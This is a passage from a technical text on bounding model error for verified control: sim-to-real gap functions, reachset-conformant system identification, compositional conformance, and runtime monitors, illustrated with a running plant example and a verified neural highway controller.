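In the running example, a solver with the correct equation would quickly return a state such as x = 12, where the error is 2.6. After retraining, the network could match the motor exactly, because the motor's push, limited to between −1 and 1, equals ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1. The proof would then give the correct limit of 10. But if the equation left out the motor's limit, the solver would find nothing wrong with the original model.

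The method also worked on equations with infinitely steep slopes at some states, where no Lipschitz bound exists and the established tool it was compared with doesn't work. The main restriction is size. Abate and colleagues note that the largest model in the annual competition for verifying nonlinear systems had seven variables.

A simulator can replace the equations. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, run a simple model and a detailed simulator from the same grid of states and inputs. They train a network to output a number at least as large as the difference between the two at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they add a constant that depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the difference and the network's output can change. They add the resulting bound, which varies with state and input, to the simple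 model before designing a controller.

In their example of a small wheeled robot, the trained network's output is at most 0.11 for one coordinate. With the constants they report, their formula adds about 0.2 to account for the points between grid points, which makes the total about as large as the 0.3 that the robot can travel in one step. A finer grid would reduce the addition, but collecting the data and training took about a day and a half even with two state variables and two inputs.

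This bound has two weak points. First, it relies on an estimate from data of how fast the difference between the model and the simulator changes. The grid covers the whole region, so this is safer than estimating a slope in one place and using it in another, but the estimate could miss a jump narrower than the grid spacing. Second, and more importantly, the bound compares the model only with the simulator, so it leaves out any error in the simulator.

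### Reachset conformance

The bounds so far mostly limit the error of a single step. Reachset conformance compares the model's reachable set with what the plant does over a whole run. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call a model conformant if its reachable set contains the plant's at every time step, for every starting state and input sequence. The plant then can't reach any output that the model can't, so a proof that the model avoids the unsafe region also holds for the plant.

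To build such a model, an engineer adds uncertain quantities, such as disturbances or sensor errors, and a solver finds the smallest ranges for which the model's reachable sets contain every measurement. The engineer can fix the equations, leave some parameters open or let the method find the equations too. The uncertainty enters the model where the physics suggests it belongs. An uncertain motor torque, for example, spreads through the dynamics and widens the sets in some directions more than in others.

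The definition covers all possible runs, but the engineer has only some of them. Lützow and Althoff write that conformance "can only be checked for the given samples but not be proven in general". Every run in the example logs fits the model with no uncertainty, so the solver sets all the uncertainty ranges to zero and returns the original model.

The approach suits contact, where smoothing caused serious problems in earlier sections. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) model a robot hitting a surface using separate equations for free motion and contact, with rules for switching between them. They allow uncertainty in the equations and at the moment of switching, so the model can keep the sharp change. An inner optimisation finds the smallest uncertainty for given parameters, and an outer one searches over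 the parameters, such as the surface's stiffness and the height at which contact begins.

They tested two planar robots, each of which struck a rigid plane five times at each of seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 metres per second. They report that the resulting models captured the uncertainty in the robots' behaviour and could greatly reduce testing in industry, where checking a contact task can take hours after even a minor change. A robot that strikes at 0.5 metres per second would again be outside the sampled speeds.

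Two later papers say more about what the samples are worth. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, bound the chance that a new run falls outside the model. If the model has d adjustable ranges and the engineer has n recorded runs, the average chance is at most

d/(n + 1).

This follows from a counting argument like the conformal one. With d ranges, at most d of n + 1 runs from the same distribution determine the sizes of the ranges, so the probability that the new run is one of them is at most d/(n + 1). The simulated pendulum has five ranges, so 200 runs give an average coverage of at least 97.5%. With 500 runs, the engineer can be more than 99.9999% confident that the coverage is at least 95%.

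In simulations, 5 of 2,400 fitted models fell below the coverage guaranteed at 99% confidence, a level that allows for about 24 such failures. In experiments that also used data from an industrial robot arm, the models covered new runs more reliably than the comparison methods, with sets of similar or smaller size. But the formula assumes that the recorded and future runs come from the same distribution. If the engineer designs the test runs specially, the guarantee applies to runs designed in that way. The high coverage it guarantees for the running logs therefore applies to starts within 3.

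The paper also distinguishes reachset conformance from two stricter relations. Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each measured sequence as a whole, and simulation conformance requires it to reproduce the internal states too. Reachset conformance is enough for a proof that the plant never enters an unsafe region. A requirement that links several moments, such as "the brake must engage within a second of the alarm", can need trace conformance.

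Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* that if the model of each part of a machine is conformant, so is the combined model, whether the parts run in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. An engineer with five parts that each come in three versions can then analyse 15 part models instead of 243 complete machines. After a design change, the engineer can enlarge the uncertainty at once and tighten it later with new measurements. The researchers tried this on a test bench for car brakes, including a hydraulic unit that they modelled from input and output data alone.

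The theorem about combining the parts' guarantees is exact, but each guarantee is still statistical. Feedback also changes the inputs each part receives, so a judge should check that the bench tests included inputs like those in the finished car.

### Checking the bound while the machine runs

Recorded data can't confirm an error bound at every state in advance, but the machine can check the bound at the states it visits. A runtime monitor compares each measured transition with the ones that the model and its error bound allow, and raises an alarm if the transition falls outside them.

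Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* uses ModelPlex, an algorithm that derives monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. A controller monitor checks whether the verified controller could have taken a proposed action. A model monitor checks whether the motion that followed is consistent with the model. As long as the model monitor accepts every step, the proof covers everything the machine has done.

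Fulton and Platzer also start with several candidate models instead of one. The controller takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and drops a model as soon as an observed transition contradicts it. Their guarantee requires that one of the candidates is accurate. Suppose the candidates for the plant in the running example have motor limits of 0.8, 1 and infinity. The engineer must at first keep the state within 8. If the engineer requests a push of 2 in the middle of the road and the plant moves by only 1, the result rules out 0.8 and infinity and extends the safe range to 10. One variant of their algorithm prefers such informative actions. If the true limit were 0.6, the same test would rule out all three candidates, and the proof would no longer apply.

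Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied these tools to a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. In 1,000 simulations the network never crashed. A verifier then checked it against a proven model of two cars and found 14,917 regions in which the network could choose an unsafe action. Sampling from these regions produced 538 crashes. One reason for the difference was that the simulator was an optimistic model of traffic, in which the cars ahead rarely or never braked, although the specification allowed them to brake hard.

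A monitor that handed control to a backup whenever the network's choice wasn't provably safe lowered the average reward from 17.63 to 16.72. Restricting the network to provably safe actions left the reward at 17.63. The crash rate in that simulator was already zero without either method, so the simulations could measure the reward lost to the monitor but not any gain in safety.

A controller monitor is reliable only if its model is accurate. Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator's "faster" command, which should never slow the car, could make it brake. A monitor that relied on the specification would misjudge that command, and only a check of the car's resulting motion would reveal the mismatch.

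Suppose the monitor on the running plant raises an alarm when the plant lands more than 0.1 further out than predicted. The outward error is 0.3x − 1, so the alarm goes off beyond x = 3.67. If the state started near the middle and drifted outwards, the controller can still bring the plant back from there, and the engineer learns that the model is wrong long before the state gets near 10. If the state starts at 12, the alarm goes off at the first step, but that is too late.

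With noise, the alarm has to be less sensitive. If the plant's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 would give a false outward alarm on about one step in six. A threshold of 0.4 cuts this to about one in 30,000, and the average error reaches 0.4 at x = 4.67, still less than halfway to the point of no return. The higher threshold works for the running plant because its error grows gradually. When a finger knocks a cup off a shelf, there is no small error first, so the monitor's first alarm comes when the cup is already moving.
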